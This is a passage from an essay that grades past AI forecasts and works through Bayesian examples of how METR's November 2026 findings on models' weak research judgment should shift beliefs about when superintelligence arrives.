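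The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* more systematically and estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later grade of 70% to 90%, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts in his comparison. Its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

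This record is impressive, although the group graded itself and the predictions graded so far were the easier ones. The scenario's most extraordinary prediction is that AI research will speed up enormously during 2027, and the world could look much the same up to the end of 2026 even if that speedup never happens. Good grades so far should increase confidence in the group's sense of ordinary AI progress more than in its account of an intelligence explosion.

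Company leaders have often been too early. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September and counted only one success, a prediction of Olympiad gold. One of the four failures, Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, dates from 2016. The other three all concerned 2025:

- Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year.
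- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AI agents would join the workforce.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would write 90% of code.

Musk was wrong, and on the usual definitions his prediction still hasn't come true a year later. The other two predictions are harder to judge, because Altman didn't say how much work agents would have to do, and the share of code written by AI depends on whose code one counts. Both look more premature than fundamentally mistaken.

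Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. This rule seems sensible for products and benchmarks, but Musk's claim shows that it isn't safe to apply to superintelligence. The website collects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how often company leaders are right in general.

### Sceptics who gave dates

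The economist Bryan Caplan made one of the clearest sceptical predictions, and he deserves credit for naming a test and a deadline. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet at even odds that no AI would get As on five of his six exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm two months later, and Caplan later lost the bet. His mistake was to treat one model's poor grade at one time as a sign of how far AI had to go.

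Marcus has a mixed record. At the start of 2025 he predicted that human-level AI would not arrive that year, contrary to Musk's forecast, that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses, and that models would continue to make things up. All three predictions were correct.

Predicting that nothing dramatic will happen within a year is usually safe, which is why the no-change method did so well in the 2022 tournament. Marcus's success counts more against Musk, who had predicted otherwise, than against someone who expected human-level AI in 2030, because that person would also have predicted none in 2025. Marcus's prediction about false statements is more informative, since many people in the industry expected the problem to be fixed quickly.

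Marcus's worst forecasts have been those that dismissed what AI would soon be able to do. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. According to Todd, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". About 14 months later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks cover many kinds of ability, from understanding a new film to making Nobel-quality discoveries, so the result will be a better test of his views than another mathematics score.

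### Todd's ranking, and his own mistakes

Todd found in October 2026 that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

He includes his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He expected AI to score 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but it scored 53% by the end of 2025. He also gave only a 7% chance of the breakthrough in mathematics by December 2027. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue. He predicted that the leading AI companies would bring in $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they had reached about $100 billion by July.

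Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points instead of a doubling.

Todd has an interest in the conclusion. He wrote a prominent article in March 2025 arguing that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and he publishes a newsletter about it. Admitting his mistakes adds less to his credibility than it usually would, because the mistakes help his case by suggesting that he was too cautious and his critics even more so. He also chose which forecasts to compare. He writes that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October, but the *Economist* article he cites attributes this claim to OpenAI.

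His main finding is probably right anyway. The 2022 tournament, which he had no part in, found the same thing about superforecasters and experts.

### What carries over to superintelligence

The tournament offered a partial test of whether people who were right about benchmarks deserve more trust about superintelligence, because participants also forecast the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and views about long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were neither especially worried nor especially calm. That may partly be because few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the result is weak evidence about whether skill at forecasting AI in particular carries over to judging long-term risk.

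Forecast errors have also been larger for benchmark scores than for revenue, and smallest for effects on the whole economy. Todd and most other forecasters, including those who badly underestimated benchmark scores, correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on growth or employment by now. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

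Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues collected longer-range economic forecasts from economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the AI experts expected growth above 4% a year. The forecasts run to 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

Underestimating benchmarks is mostly a mistake about speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives superintelligence an 80% chance of being achievable, and a median wait of 30 years if it is. Then she learns that AI is moving twice as fast as she thought, and halves the wait to 15 years. With a constant yearly chance of success, her forecasts change like this:

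| Superintelligence arrives | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2036 | 17% | 30% |
| By 2056 | 40% | 60% |
| By 2126 | 72% | 79% |
| Ever | 80% | 80% |

Halving the wait nearly doubles the forecast for the next ten years but doesn't change the eventual forecast. If some barrier will stop AI short of superintelligence, faster progress only means that AI will reach it sooner. Halving the wait is also a generous assumption, because AI masters tests with fixed questions much faster than it overcomes broad weaknesses.

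The probability someone gives to eventual superintelligence should rise if their doubts implied that AI would fail at something it has now done. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible because machines can't produce original mathematics no longer has that reason. But someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence, or thinks machines will never learn well from experience, could have predicted all these test scores correctly and kept the same doubts.

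## A full example: weak judgment in METR's tests of November 2026

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring made its original tasks less open-ended and reduced the need for value judgments. In November 2026, METR added tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

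According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. But the same article says that METR now rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a design can meet the bar by being competent, even if it isn't worth building. If the bar does mean usefulness, the best models have already roughly reached it, and the result is much weaker evidence against early superintelligence.

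### Is the failure real?

People can do the task, since METR's researchers design useful evaluations for a living. But "useful to METR" is a demanding standard that probably requires an idea specialists haven't already had, and many good researchers in other fields would also fail to meet it.

It would help to know how often METR's staff would approve of designs by people. Suppose, for illustration, that they would find one in ten human designs useful. If AI designs were just as good, there would still be a 35% chance that none of ten was useful, so that result would be weak evidence that the AI designs were worse. With fifty designs, the chance would be only about 0.5%. The philosophy task did compare the models with people, and the models did worse. But philosophy has no answer key, so a low score could partly reflect a difference in taste.

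The models may also have lacked information. A METR researcher who proposes an evaluation knows what colleagues have tried and why they gave up on it. A model has this background only if someone provides it, and more of it might considerably improve the model's designs.

Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, so the result doesn't cover the systems that companies use internally. That matters most for a forecast of superintelligence by 2028, because those internal systems would be the ones speeding up research.

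These doubts don't justify dismissing the result. Two quite different tasks point to the same weakness, and even the favourable description of Opus 5.5 is only "borderline". Current models probably have worse judgment than good researchers, but it is unclear by how much.

### How long might it last?

METR rated models "clearly below the bar" about a year ago, so the measured limitation is at least a year old. Of the seven tests in the earlier table of limitations, an estimated 63% last more than three years, which would give models a little under a 40% chance of passing METR's test by the end of 2028. Using all twelve limitations instead gives a chance of about 20%.

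Both figures are probably too low for this test, because the best models are already near the bar. Weak judgment in general could last much longer, as the broad weaknesses in that table have. A model could learn what METR's researchers like in an evaluation without getting better at choosing research projects.

### Is it a limit of the training method?

Reinforcement learning works only if developers can score a model's attempts. They can check a million programs or proofs automatically, but if a METR researcher took an hour to judge each evaluation design, judging a thousand would take half a working year. Even then, each score would only be an opinion, because nobody knows whether an evaluation reveals anything about a model until someone has built and run it.

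This explanation fits where AI has improved fastest. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes large gains from reasoning models where answers are easy to verify. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% in less than a year. Benchmarks have a similar bias. Naam points out that evaluators need tasks they can mark mechanically, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. So developers can train most easily on the same kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure best.

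If this is the cause, the limit applies to one way of training, not to all machines. People develop good judgment from slow and ambiguous feedback, so learning it that way is possible. Developers might also find a way around the problem quite soon. Bengio and colleagues note that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, and they take this as a sign that better techniques remain to be discovered.

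The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" suggests that judgment is already improving, either because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over or because developers have found other ways to train it. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings a year apart, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### What two readers should conclude

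The next step is to estimate how likely this result would be for each possible arrival date. The numbers here are illustrations, not measurements.

If superintelligence is coming by the end of 2028, 0.5 is a reasonable chance of seeing a result this weak. We might expect the best models of late 2026 to have good research judgment already, but they could still acquire it in the next two years, and the test might understate their ability. If superintelligence comes between 2029 and 2040, the chance might be 0.85, because there is much more time to fix the problem. If it comes later or never, the chance might be 0.95.

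The table shows the earlier calculation for two readers with very different priors. One thinks superintelligence will probably arrive by 2040, and the other thinks it is as likely as not to arrive this century.

| When superintelligence arrives | Chance of this result | His prior | His posterior | Her prior | Her posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2028 | 0.5 | 40% | 27% | 5% | 3% |
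| 2029–2040 | 0.85 | 35% | 40% | 15% | 14% |
| 2041–2100 | 0.95 | 15% | 19% | 30% | 31% |
| After 2100 or never | 0.95 | 10% | 13% | 50% | 52% |

His forecast for 2028 falls by about a third, but his forecast for arrival by 2100 falls only from 90% to 87%. Her forecast for 2100 falls from 50% to 48%, and her other forecasts also barely change, because she already expected models to be weak in 2026.

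### Which assumption matters most?

The next table changes one of the assumed chances at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | His forecast for 2028 | His forecast for 2100 | Her forecast for 2028 | Her forecast for 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 87% | 3% | 48% |
| By 2028: 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 13% | 85% | 1% | 47% |
| By 2028: 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 37% | 89% | 4% | 49% |
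| 2029–2040: 0.6 instead of 0.85 | 31% | 85% | 3% | 46% |
| 2041–2100: 0.7 instead of 0.95 | 29% | 86% | 3% | 43% |

His forecast for 2028, which ranges from 13% to 37%, depends most on the chance for the earliest interval. That chance depends largely on whether AI can automate AI research without good judgment. Someone who thinks choosing the right experiments is the main bottleneck should use about 0.2. Someone should use a number closer to 0.8 if they think a company can run thousands of experiments and keep whatever improves the scores, or if they read "borderline above the bar" to mean that the best designs are nearly useful.

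Her forecast for 2100 depends most on the 2041–2100 row, because most of her probability of arrival falls in those years. But a number as low as 0.7 is hard to justify for dates so far away.

As in the earlier example, her forecast for 2100 falls much further only if the chance is low in every row before 2100. If it is 0.5 in all three rows, her forecast drops to about 34% and his to 83%. A critic who thinks weak judgment shows that superintelligence will never come is implicitly assuming numbers like these.

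The priors matter even more than the likelihoods. He would have to lower the 0.5 to about 0.07 for the result to bring his 40% for 2028 down to her original 5%. That would mean being nearly certain that a world two years from superintelligence would already have models with good judgment.

### If next year's models pass

Both readers should decide now what would count as a pass. A reasonable standard is that METR's researchers, without knowing which designs are the AI's, find them useful about as often as their colleagues' designs. They should also check that the model isn't just imitating evaluations METR has already published.

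A pass in late 2027 wouldn't be very surprising, given the improvement over the past year. Suppose its chance is 0.9 if superintelligence is coming by 2028, 0.6 if it is coming in 2029–2040, and 0.4 otherwise. The forecasts would then change as follows:

| Forecast | Now | After a pass | After another failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His, for 2028 | 27% | 40% | 7% |
| His, for 2100 | 87% | 92% | 80% |
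| Hers, for 2028 | 3% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Hers, for 2100 | 48% | 53% | 44% |

A pass would take his forecast for 2028 back to about where it started. Another failure would lower it by 20 points, because he thinks a pass is more likely than not.

These figures ignore the year that will have gone by. If he had put a third of his 27% on superintelligence arriving before the new test, and it hadn't, a pass would leave him at about 30% instead of 40%.

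Her response should depend on why she doubts that superintelligence will arrive this century. If she expects a war or a ban to prevent it, a forecast of about 53% is sensible. But if she doubts it mostly because she believes machines can't acquire judgment, she should assign a much lower probability to a pass in the "never" case, say 0.1, and a pass would then raise her forecast for 2100 to about 82%. A sceptic who relies on this weakness should be prepared to change her forecast by that much.

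### The same weakness in company data

OpenAI has also described weak judgment in its own agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. They often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

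OpenAI's report probably describes the same weakness METR found, so he should estimate how likely the report was given METR's result. Suppose that probability is 0.9 if superintelligence arrives by 2028 and 0.97 if it doesn't. His 27% then falls only to about 26%. If he treated the report as independent and applied the original likelihoods again, his estimate would fall to 17%.

He could then make the same mistake a third time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives early evidence from a new Epoch AI evaluation that it can't. Counting that as independent too would bring him down to 10%. Naam's essay would add even less, since much of it rests on the same OpenAI data.

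METR's tests and OpenAI's report only partly overlap, though. TechRadar gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis, but only 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI reports an even lower rate for the software that runs finished models. If the lack of automatic checks were the agents' main difficulty, we would expect them to do best at software. The communication tasks may just be easier, but some of the software failures probably have a cause that METR's judgment tasks didn't measure, so those failures deserve some separate weight as evidence.

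Company data could also show whether weak judgment slows research down, which METR's tests can't. If agents kept choosing poor experiments but a company's models improved faster, he should raise the 0.5, because good judgment would matter less for reaching superintelligence. If researchers spent most of their time correcting the agents' choices, he should lower it.
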